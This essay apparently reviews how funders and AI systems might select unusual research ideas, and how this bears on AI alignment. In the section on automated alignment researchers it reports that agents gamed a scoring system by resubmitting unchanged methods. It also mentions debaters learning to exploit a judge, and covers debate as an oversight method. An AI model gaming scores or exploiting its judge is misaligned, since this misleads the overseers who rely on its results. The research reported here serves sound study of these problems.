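A group that small allows only a rough comparison of average output and gives almost no information about rare hits. Researchers would need about 6,000 independent papers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 1 to 1.57 per cent. Funders would probably have to pool their results for many years to reach that number.

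### Starting small

A funder can also make a small grant first and pay for the rest only if the early results are good. Suppose a full project costs £1 million and has a 10 per cent chance of working, but a £100,000 pilot would show whether the method is sound. Funding ten projects in full costs £10 million and produces one success on average. Running ten pilots and completing the one project that works costs £1.9 million. Even if pilots wrongly ruled out half of the projects that would have worked, each success would cost about £2.9 million.

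IceCube shows why a pilot can be useful. The original proposal assumed the ice would be clear enough for the detectors at around 500 metres, but the team had to go about 1,000 metres deeper. The National Science Foundation had made a small grant, without outside review, to find out whether drilling was feasible.

Franzoni and Stephan recommend this approach when a project's value is clear but its chance of success is not. At an archaeological site, the team may be certain to find something, but nobody knows whether it will be important. For such projects, they suggest a small exploratory grant followed by a new review. When reviewers can estimate neither the value nor the chance of success, they suggest giving universities general funds and letting them decide how to distribute the money.

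A funder can end a project early and still support the scientist, so doing this need not contradict the lesson of the Howard Hughes study. The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme also tries to protect careers. It offers up to €175,000 for two years, and applicants need at least a half-time research post that the grant doesn't pay for. It does not fund doctoral students, because a failed project could hurt them more.

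The programme combines several of the methods above. Two board members score each anonymous proposal from 1 to 5. If their scores differ sharply, the proposal goes into a separate group that the jury can consider even if the average score is too low for automatic review. The jury selects some proposals outright, and the board then draws about the same number by lot from the others that the jury considers worth funding. By 2025, the programme had funded 107 of 1,135 proposals.

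*Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) reports that citations varied more for the programme's projects than for FWF's ordinary grants. About a fifth of the grant holders surveyed said that their original approach had failed. That seems low for a programme that tells applicants to have the courage to fail. The projects may have been less risky than intended, or researchers may be reluctant to call their own work a failure.

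The evidence on whether the programme selects bolder ideas is mixed. Vingre and colleagues found that funded researchers' work became more novel than that of unsuccessful applicants. But 31 per cent of winners strongly agreed that their project challenged core assumptions in their field, compared with 38 per cent of unsuccessful applicants, a difference that could be due to chance. Vingre and colleagues also report that novelty mattered more, and past citations less, under the lottery. A fair draw cannot favour novel proposals, so this pattern must come from the jury's choice of proposals to enter in the draw, or from chance.

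Winners reported €47.5 million in later grants connected with their projects, almost three times the €16.3 million the programme had spent. This suggests that small grants can lead to larger projects, but successful researchers might have won some of that money anyway.

Programme managers can make similar decisions while a project is under way. ARPA-E, an American agency for energy research, accepts projects with a high risk of technical failure and drops those that perform poorly. A manager who follows the work closely can also see how hard a team is trying. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, scientists have no reason to avoid useful risks when their effort is visible.

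Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* that ARPA-E's managers preferred proposals that divided reviewers, especially if at least one reviewer thought highly of them. This shows that managers choose differently from a panel that follows average scores, but not that the projects they choose produce better results. Managers also have to be willing to use their discretion, and the National Science Foundation's staff used theirs only sparingly.

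## Can AI systems find valuable unusual combinations?

AI systems can easily produce unusual combinations, but neither they nor human experts are good at choosing the valuable ones in advance. AI has done best on problems where a quick test can show which ideas work. In August 2026, AI agents found better fixes for several measurable failures of AI models than experienced researchers had proposed. When language models choose between safety proposals by reading them, most agree with experts about as often as they would by chance.

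### Migraine and magnesium

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, made the early case for using machines to recombine knowledge. In 1988 he argued that medical journals already contained good evidence for a link between migraine and a lack of magnesium, but nobody had put it together. Some papers reported that magnesium inhibits spreading depression, a wave of reduced activity that crosses the surface of the brain. Others connected spreading depression with migraine attacks. The two groups of researchers hardly ever cited each other. This was one of eleven connections Swanson found. Another was that magnesium, like some drugs for preventing migraine, blocks the flow of calcium into cells.

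In literature-based discovery, if one literature links A to B and another links B to C, a possible link between A and C is worth investigating. Swanson used a computer to search a medical database but judged for himself which links were plausible. He hypothesized a link between magnesium and migraine, and later trials of magnesium for preventing migraine had mixed results.

The method suggests far too many links. A term like "inflammation" connects almost everything in medicine to everything else. Gu and Krenn (2026), in *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, built a map of 123,128 scientific concepts, which can form about 7.6 billion pairs. Only 168 million of these pairs, or about 2 per cent, had appeared together in the titles and abstracts of 58 million papers. Untried combinations are plentiful, as Weitzman's model of growth would predict.

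### Ideas for 110 research leaders

Gu and Krenn used their map to suggest projects to research group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a large German research organisation. Each suggestion was for a collaboration between the group leader and an unnamed colleague. The language model GPT-4 wrote each suggestion after proposing, criticising and revising several ways to combine the two researchers' work.

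GPT-4 received one of three inputs: a pair of concepts, one from each researcher's recent papers, that a neural network predicted would lead to highly cited work if combined; a random pair; or only the titles of the two researchers' papers. The 110 participating group leaders gave 4,451 ratings, from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting).

| What GPT-4 received | Average rating | Share rated 4 or 5 |
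|---|---|---|
| Concepts expected to be highly cited | 2.35 | 23.3% |
| Random concepts | 2.45 | 25.2% |
| Paper titles only | 2.41 | 26.2% |

More than a third of all suggestions got the lowest rating, but a quarter got a 4 or 5. A group leader who read all 48 of their suggestions would therefore find about 12 that seemed worth more thought. Using a citation forecast to choose the concepts did not help, and may have made the suggestions slightly less interesting.

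Group leaders preferred suggestions built on less common and less cited concepts. They also preferred colleagues whose work was close to their own, but only weakly (correlation about −0.22). The further a colleague's work is from the group leader's, the further the idea is from what the leader knows and cares about, so this second preference does not show that distant combinations are less interesting in general.

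Gu and Krenn then tried to predict which suggestions would get a 4 or 5. Given one suggestion that did and one that did not, a later model, GPT-4o, ranked the higher-rated one first 67 per cent of the time. A neural network given only the map and earlier ratings did so 63 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Group leaders had given a 4 or 5 to 49 per cent of the network's five highest-ranked suggestions, about twice the usual rate. Some of that success may come from recognising generous raters, since the same people could appear in both the training and the test data. Nobody has yet used such predictions to choose new suggestions and then checked whether group leaders like them more.

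In a small comparison, six group leaders in physics-related fields rated ideas without knowing who or what had written them. They gave a 4 or 5 to 29 per cent of ideas from doctoral students, 25 per cent from GPT-4 and 33 per cent from the newer GPT-5.2. These differences could easily be due to chance. The students also had only ten minutes per idea and no internet access, so the comparison is weak evidence about an expert's best ideas.

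### When researchers carried out the ideas

An interesting idea may still fail. Si, Hashimoto and Yang evaluated research ideas about language processing before and after researchers carried them out. Their AI system retrieved relevant papers, wrote 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. In the first study, 79 reviewers, mostly doctoral students in computer science, rated the AI-generated ideas as more novel than those from human experts.

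In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas from either source, and reviewers scored the finished work. The table shows how the average scores, on a ten-point scale, changed from the idea to the finished project, using figures collected in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

| Rating | AI-generated ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
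| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the work was done, reviewers scored the AI-generated ideas 6.00 for expected effectiveness and the experts' ideas 4.83. Afterwards, the AI-generated ideas scored 4.13 and the experts' ideas 4.78, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The fall in novelty ratings is surprising, because carrying out an idea doesn't change what had already been published. A score based on references would stay the same, but a reader's impression can change. A proposal may sound original while its details are vague, then turn out to use a familiar method once somebody builds it. Novelty still fell less than the other three ratings, so reviewers seem to have misjudged whether the AI-generated ideas would work more than whether they were new.

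The tournament may have made the problem worse. Out of thousands of ideas, it picked the ones that read best to a language model. If the same qualities impress human readers, reviewers would have seen many ideas that sounded better than they worked in practice.

The experts' ideas kept their average scores on three of the four ratings, but reviewers may still have been unable to predict which ideas would succeed, because overrating some projects and underrating others would cancel out in the average. The study also covers only one field and a language model from 2024, so newer models may do better.

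The result partly supports grant reviewers who doubt very novel proposals. They may be reacting to the same gap between how good an idea sounds and how well it works.

### More impact, fewer topics

Even if AI helps individual scientists, it could lead them all towards the same topics. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But the range of topics studied shrank by just under 5 per cent.

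The career gains are probably not all due to AI, since ambitious and well-funded scientists may adopt new tools sooner. Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the fact that AI tools work best where there is plenty of data, so scientists who use them gather in the same areas. Most of these scientists were using AI to analyse data, not to suggest ideas, so we can't infer from the finding whether idea generators narrow research too.

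*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) seems to conflict with this finding, because it reports that papers using AI combine knowledge in more novel ways and receive more citations. Both findings can be true. If a hundred chemists each apply the same kind of neural network to a large data set, every paper may cite an unusual mix of chemistry and computer science, but the hundred papers together may cover fewer topics than the work they replaced.

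AI reviewers could add to the narrowing. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) describes evidence that reviews written by language models focus on technical validity, with less attention to novelty than in experts' reviews.

### Automated alignment researchers

AI agents have had more success with alignment problems that a computer can score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten failures in small, openly available models. The failures included deception and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

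The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, began by surveying the literature. Five of them then worked on the same failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, submitted it for scoring and shared the result with the others before trying again.

Each test measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's performance and perfect performance a method closed. The method's score was the geometric mean of these shares across three to five tests. A method that closed 40, 40 and 10 per cent of the gap on three tests would score 25 per cent (the cube root of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1). A method that brought no improvement on just one test would score zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were excluded.

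For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On all ten failures, the agents' best method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's general abilities. A researcher who could see which test had gone wrong might have fixed the idea and tried again. The agents' advantage may therefore come more from repeated testing than from better first ideas.

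It also did not depend much on unusual ideas. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on published work. Removing the literature survey lowered the best sycophancy score from 29 to 21 per cent, although this compares single runs. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

Chen and colleagues also tried accepting only methods that a language model judged sufficiently new. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. The novel methods did at least as well on the main tests. In a separate audit using simulated conversations, the novel method was much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. Two cases are too few to say whether novelty helps on average.

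A scoring system can also reward the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) points out that people still have to decide what to measure. Some questions are hard to turn into a score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on more capable models.

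### Judging safety proposals

For questions like that, somebody has to judge a proposal by reading it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models make the same choices as safety researchers. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one at least two points higher than the other.

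The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher's choice 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. The lowest-scoring model agreed about 41 per cent of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points, so most of the scores are indistinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

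Baig and colleagues found that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

The researchers' 77 per cent also overstates how good human judgement is. Before discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of others only 53 per cent of the time. After discussion, agreement reached 68 per cent when the researcher was strongly confident, and it rose further only when Baig and colleagues limited the comparison to pairs with large differences in score. A funder choosing between two similar proposals should expect much less agreement.

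The models also had no chance to discuss their choices. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of the test's creators conceded that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other. Another commenter estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

More importantly, nobody carried out the proposals, so the test can show whether a model's judgment could substitute for a researcher's, but not whether the researcher's judgment is right. A model scores lower when its choice differs from the researchers', even if its choice would have led to better research. This limitation is serious given the fall in scores that Si and colleagues found.

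Poor judgement could be dangerous if AI systems take over more alignment research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that such research could contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. Developers might then be wrongly confident that a model is safe.

### Whether producing or choosing is scarcer

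Where there is no quick, reliable test, the ability to choose good ideas is now scarcer than the ability to generate them. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 ideas, 10 of which would work if somebody carried them out. The table shows the results when judges of different accuracy decide which ideas to pursue. A judge's accuracy is both the chance of approving an idea that would work and the chance of rejecting one that would not.

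| Judge's accuracy | Working ideas approved | Other ideas approved | Projects carried out per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 5 | 495 | 100 |
| 60% | 6 | 396 | 67 |
| 77% | 7.7 | 228 | 31 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 9.9 | 2 |

Writing 10,000 ideas instead of 1,000 of the same quality would produce ten times as many successes, but each success would still take as many projects. A better judge of ideas reduces the number of projects needed per success, and an accurate test reduces it greatly. Chen's agents could make about 150 attempts because each took half an hour of training. A laboratory whose projects take two years could not make that many.

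A higher share of good ideas would also help. If 50 of the 1,000 ideas worked instead of 10, a judge with 60 per cent accuracy would select only about 14 projects for each success. But it is not clear how to make AI systems achieve this. Supplying GPT-4 with concepts from a map of 58 million papers worked no better than giving it a few titles.

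## Should AI alignment expect breakthroughs from combining fields?

AI alignment researchers can expect useful ideas from other fields, but the record so far gives little reason to expect breakthroughs. They have borrowed tools from neuroscience, complexity theory and statistics and tested several on large models, but none has yet been shown to make a powerful AI system safe. Resolution, a non-profit that alignment researchers launched in June 2026, says that no existing non-profit working on alignment theory has yet changed how deep learning works at the largest scale. Its founders have a stake in arguing that a new organisation is needed, but their claim also covers Timaeus, the non-profit that several of them came from.

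### Sparse coding

Sparse coding began as a theory of vision. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to represent natural images using only a few active units at a time, and its units came to resemble cells in the visual cortex. Researchers later used the same principle to study what happens inside language models, where a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

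One explanation for these mixed responses is that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving each concept its own direction. If so, the list of numbers x inside a model at a given moment is a sum

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where each f is a concept's direction and almost all of the strengths a are zero. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It learns to rebuild x from as few of them as possible, by minimising

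‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt version, z is the list of strengths it used and λ sets the penalty for using many.

In 2023 Bricken and others found directions in a small model that matched concepts such as DNA sequences. The same team soon applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, and researchers at OpenAI applied it to GPT-4. Few ideas from other fields have spread through alignment research as quickly, but the method has also been the clearest disappointment among them.

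*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, the autoencoders accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the data. But three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and the best recovered 43 per cent.

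They then compared autoencoders trained on real language models with versions in which key parts stayed at or near random values. The table shows the scores, where 1 is the best possible.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How easily the directions can be interpreted | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a given concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
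| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This shows that the usual tests could barely distinguish a learned set of directions from a largely random one. It does not prove that trained autoencoders learn nothing, since even the partly random versions learned some of their parts. Korznikov and colleagues also cite poor results on practical tasks, including those in a 2025 report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which then gave the method a lower priority.

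Olshausen and Field could compare their units with recordings from real cells, and that check made their method convincing in neuroscience. Alignment researchers who use the method have no equivalent check, because nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model.

### Interactive proofs

Complexity theorists study interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues adapted the idea in 2018 by proposing that two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a less capable judge.

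Suppose one AI system reports the result of a calculation with a million steps, and another says the result is wrong. The first states what the computer's memory held halfway through. The second says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat the process on that half. After 20 rounds only one step is left, and the judge can check it by hand.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) states formally that debate can certify answers to exactly the problems in PSPACE if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the problem's size. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. With only one AI system and no questioning, the judge could check only answers that come with a short proof, such as a completed sudoku.

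*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* calls it "tempting" to conclude that people could supervise AI systems on problems this hard, but certifying a correct answer is not the same as training a model to produce one. It is unclear how people could design training for a task they cannot do themselves. Resolution, which Irving leads, similarly accepts that debate is useless if practical training cannot reach the safe outcomes the theory describes.

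A dishonest debater can also make an argument that is persuasive but too complicated to check. Theorists have proposed new rules to deal with this, including a set in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) with guarantees that hold even in the worst case.

Experiments have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people and AI models to choose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, before and after an argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

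| Judge and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41% | 58% |
| One person, a single AI adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

Individual human judges improved but finished only slightly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant. The rise on related questions, from 51 to 58 per cent, was not significant either, although Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over.

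*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used coding and logic problems whose answers a program can check. One model proposed an answer, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them.

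Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, because a single criticism supplied almost all of the benefit. In the theory, repeated exchanges let a weak judge settle very hard problems. This idea, borrowed from complexity theory, contributed almost nothing in this test, where most of the benefit came from the much older practice of asking for a second opinion. The exchanges might matter more when developers use debate to train models, which Elasky and colleagues did not test.

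Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Kenton and others as the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. They also describe a study by Wells and others in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, deals with models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same predictions. Daniel Murfet left a tenured post in pure mathematics to apply the theory to alignment at Timaeus, so he changed subject but brought a specialised technique with him.

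The central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how tightly the data constrain a trained model. Some parameter settings have a loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) within a small amount ε of the trained model's. As ε shrinks, the total volume of these settings shrinks roughly like ε^λ.

For example, suppose two models each have two parameters, u and v. If the first model's loss is u² + v², both parameters must be near zero for the loss to be low, and the settings with a loss below ε form a disc. Making ε 100 times smaller makes the disc's area 100 times smaller, so λ is 1. If the second model's loss is (u + v)², a rise in u can cancel a fall in v, and the settings form a strip. The same change in ε makes the strip's area only 10 times smaller, so λ is ½. The data constrain the second model less, even though it has the same number of parameters.

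According to *Patterning* (2026), the theory implies that, among solutions that fit the data equally well, Bayesian learning favours those with a lower coefficient. Alignment researchers want to know which solution training will favour, because two models can behave identically in training and differently afterwards. But developers train neural networks by gradient descent, not exact Bayesian learning, so the result may not carry over fully.

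Researchers have used the coefficient to identify stages of learning in small language models, and applied it and related methods to models with up to 9 billion parameters. The first test against a known mechanism in a pretrained language model came in November 2026. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how a billion-parameter model learned to match brackets. They identified the components responsible by removing or altering each component's output, then tested whether the geometry of the loss would have pointed to the same components.

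It did so only partly. Across 154 stages of training, changes in how steeply the loss rose around a component correlated with changes in how much the component mattered (median 0.51). But most of this correlation reflected a trend shared by the whole model, so steepness would not help much in locating a particular mechanism. Steepness is also an older measure that doesn't require singular learning theory. Other measures were more specific to each component, though one did not track the growth of a component whose role had already formed. The theory has produced measurements that work on fairly large models, but it is unclear how much they add to existing ones.

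### Self-other overlap

The human brain's responses when thinking about oneself and about others partly overlap. *Self-Other Overlap*, by AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research, cites a large body of evidence linking this overlap to helpful behaviour. Marc Carauleanu leads the company's work on the idea. Carauleanu's presentation for the Foresight Institute, also titled *Self-Other Overlap*, traces the idea to research on the neuroscience of empathy and altruism.

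*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) describes the method. A program gives a language model two similar prompts, one about the model itself and one about somebody else, and measures the difference between the model's internal responses. It then adjusts the model to reduce the difference. Training three models five times each took about 65 minutes in total. The researchers then tested whether the models would deceive somebody in a written scenario.

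The method needs few resources, which is an advantage because other researchers can easily try it. But the analogy with empathy is loose. The evidence from humans shows that overlap and kindness are correlated, but not that creating overlap makes anyone kinder. A language model's internal responses to the words "I" and "you" may also have little in common with a person's sense of self. The test scenario measures only one kind of deception, so a model could become honest in that scenario and still deceive in other ways.

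### A selected sample

These four cases are a poor guide to how often borrowing succeeds, because they are the ones people remember. Somebody who tried an idea from ecology or linguistics for six months and then dropped it probably wouldn't publish a paper about it. Nobody has counted these attempts, but if there were 40 for each of the four cases, borrowing would look much less promising.

All four projects also rely heavily on ordinary machine learning. Sparse autoencoders are small neural networks, and self-other overlap is a form of fine-tuning, the standard way to adjust an existing model. Debate uses language models as debaters, and researchers estimate the learning coefficient using a variant of the usual training procedure. The four projects resemble the papers with the highest hit rates, which combine a few unusual sources with very conventional ones. But their reference lists may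 not fit that pattern when scored, and the resemblance does not show that the mix makes alignment methods work.

The largest bibliometric study of the area, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), examines collaboration rather than citations. Roytburg and Miller used keywords to divide 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 into safety (topics such as deceptive models and loss of control) and ethics (topics such as bias and accountability). About 45 per cent were purely about safety, 46 per cent purely about ethics and 9 per cent mixed.

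Roytburg and Miller found that 83 per cent of collaborations were within one of the two communities. Their figures imply that random pairing would have produced about 51 per cent. The links between the communities depend on a small number of people and papers. Five per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of these links, and when Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a community rose to 91 per cent.

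The separation may be less complete than these figures suggest, because 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers used keywords from both areas. The study also leaves out preprints and online forums, where much alignment research first appears. Most importantly, safety is much closer to ethics than to, say, algebraic geometry. The study shows that alignment researchers seldom work with one nearby group, but it doesn't show whether they cite distant fields or do better work when they do.

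### Is alignment a special case?

Most of the evidence about unusual combinations comes from established sciences, where an outsider competes with specialists who know which methods work. Alignment is young and has few settled methods, so its specialists have less of an advantage and outside ideas could be more valuable. The pivot penalty might therefore be smaller in alignment, though Hill and colleagues found it across many fields and did not test alignment.

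There is also reason to doubt that refining current methods will be enough. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), evhub, a researcher at Anthropic, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. AE Studio says that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers expect today's methods to solve the problem before human-level AI arrives, though this figure supports its own case for neglected ideas.

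Irving makes a related argument in *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote as he prepared to leave the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). He thinks safety teams at AI companies choose from a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink and partly because they favour work only a company can do. He adds that no single approach to alignment is very likely to succeed.

If he is right, an outside idea can be worth funding even when it is less promising than the usual ones. Suppose that ten company projects all rely on the same assumption, which has a 20 per cent chance of being true, and all succeed if it is. An eleventh project that relies on the same assumption would not change the chance of at least one success. An unrelated project with only a 5 per cent chance would raise it from 20 to 24 per cent. This is an argument for ideas that would fail for different reasons. Such ideas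 can come from within machine learning, and bringing in economists would not guarantee them, since the economists could all share the same mistaken assumption.

The need for a few large advances supports taking risks, but gives little guidance on where to look for those advances. Citation studies cannot provide that guidance, because a method can be popular among researchers without making anything safer. Sparse autoencoders, for example, spread quickly and scored well on the usual tests before anyone discovered that partly random versions scored about as well. A funder who judged the method by its popularity would have missed this problem.

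### Short timelines

The delay in recognising novel work matters more if powerful AI arrives soon. Resolution thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may arrive within a few years. Highly novel papers from 2001 had an advantage only from the fourth year, so a new idea might be accepted after developers have made the decisions it should have influenced.

A project's speed can matter as much as its chance of success. Suppose a familiar project takes two years and has a 4 per cent chance of producing an important method, while a project that combines distant fields takes six years and has an 8 per cent chance. If two years has a 90 per cent chance of being soon enough and six years has a 40 per cent chance, the familiar project has a 3.6 per cent chance of helping in time and the slower project has a 3.2 per cent chance. The slower project would be better if six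 years had more than a 45 per cent chance of being soon enough.

However, citations lag behind practical use, because an AI company can adopt a method the week it appears. Researchers scaled sparse autoencoders from small models to some of the largest in about a year, because laboratories already had the equipment and skills to do it.

Debate took much longer, with eight years between Irving's proposal and the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking. Much of that delay was probably because language models in 2018 could not argue well enough for a serious test, rather than because researchers resisted an unfamiliar idea. A similar proposal made today could have its first test within weeks.

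Automation might speed up theoretical work too. Resolution plans to use AI agents heavily and argues that theory makes this safer, because researchers can discard a false lead if either a proof or an experiment fails. Having both checks would help with the shortage of reliable ways to judge AI-generated ideas. But Resolution's proofs will be about simplified cases, and it is not confident that automation will work in time.

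Faster publishing would help less. The new Alignment Journal pays its reviewers and gives them a bonus for finishing early. That could take months off the wait for publication, but researchers would still need time to learn an unfamiliar method and build on it.

Short timelines therefore favour borrowed ideas that researchers can test on existing models within a year or two over proposals that first need a new community of specialists. But timelines are uncertain, and a funder who prepared only for the shortest ones would regret it if powerful AI took 15 years.

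### Hits-based giving

The largest philanthropic funder of alignment research has long accepted that many of its grants will fail. In *Hits-based Giving* (2016), Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, wrote that it would support projects more than 90 per cent likely to fail if the expected benefit was large enough. He compared two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 early deaths and the other with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. He regards them as equally good, so he accepts risk without favouring it.

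He gives three reasons to think the best grants will often be risky. Some past gambles had enormous effects, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution. Philanthropists can wait longer than companies and don't have to justify themselves as much as governments do. And investors in new companies already rely on a few big successes to pay for many failures.

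He therefore thinks a funder seeking hits should look for important and neglected problems, consider the best and worst plausible outcomes, and rely on people who understand the subject deeply. In his view, the funder should not insist on strong evidence, a high chance of success or agreement among experts.

The historical examples are the weakest part of the argument. Karnofsky acknowledges in a footnote that they may suffer from survivorship bias, since nobody knows how many similar gambles failed. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a post on an effective philanthropy forum, proposed checking the funder's own record and offered $1,500 to anyone who would do it. Without that check, a funder cannot tell a normal run of failures from bad judgement.

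Karnofsky also accepts that staff will sometimes fund their friends, or ideas that appeal mainly to people in their own circle, because excluding these projects might mean missing the best ones. His staff disclose such ties to decision-makers and look for opposing views. But people who know each other well tend to share assumptions, so their projects are more likely to fail together.

### Where the money goes now

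Alignment funding has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, which described the terms in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution will receive $108 million in any case and up to $52 million more depending on its hiring and its need for computing. It brings together the people behind debate and singular learning theory, and plans to add other areas such as game theory.

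Resolution argues that researchers from different fields should work in one organisation because they can fill gaps in each other's work. For example, singular learning theory might show when to intervene during training, and debate might show what to change. If separate groups share ideas only every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they will have six chances to learn from each other.

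People who talk every day may agree too soon, like the fast learners in March's simulation. Resolution plans to give each research director substantial freedom over their area, which could reduce this risk, although all of them will report to Irving.

Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The British agency ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams in its Safeguarded AI programme that specialise in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and in formal verification (proving that software behaves as intended).

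The clearest attempt to recruit from many fields is AISI's Alignment Project. The UK government's official call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, said that progress "won't come from one discipline alone". AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60, about 7.5 per cent of all applications and 59 per cent of the shortlist.

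The total of £27 million, about £450,000 per project, included £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. One project will use mechanism design, the economics of setting rules and incentives, to study how to control AI systems. Another, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, is testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make them easier to predict.

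AISI announced the winners in February 2026, so it is too early to judge their results. It had planned to open a second round in the summer, but now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

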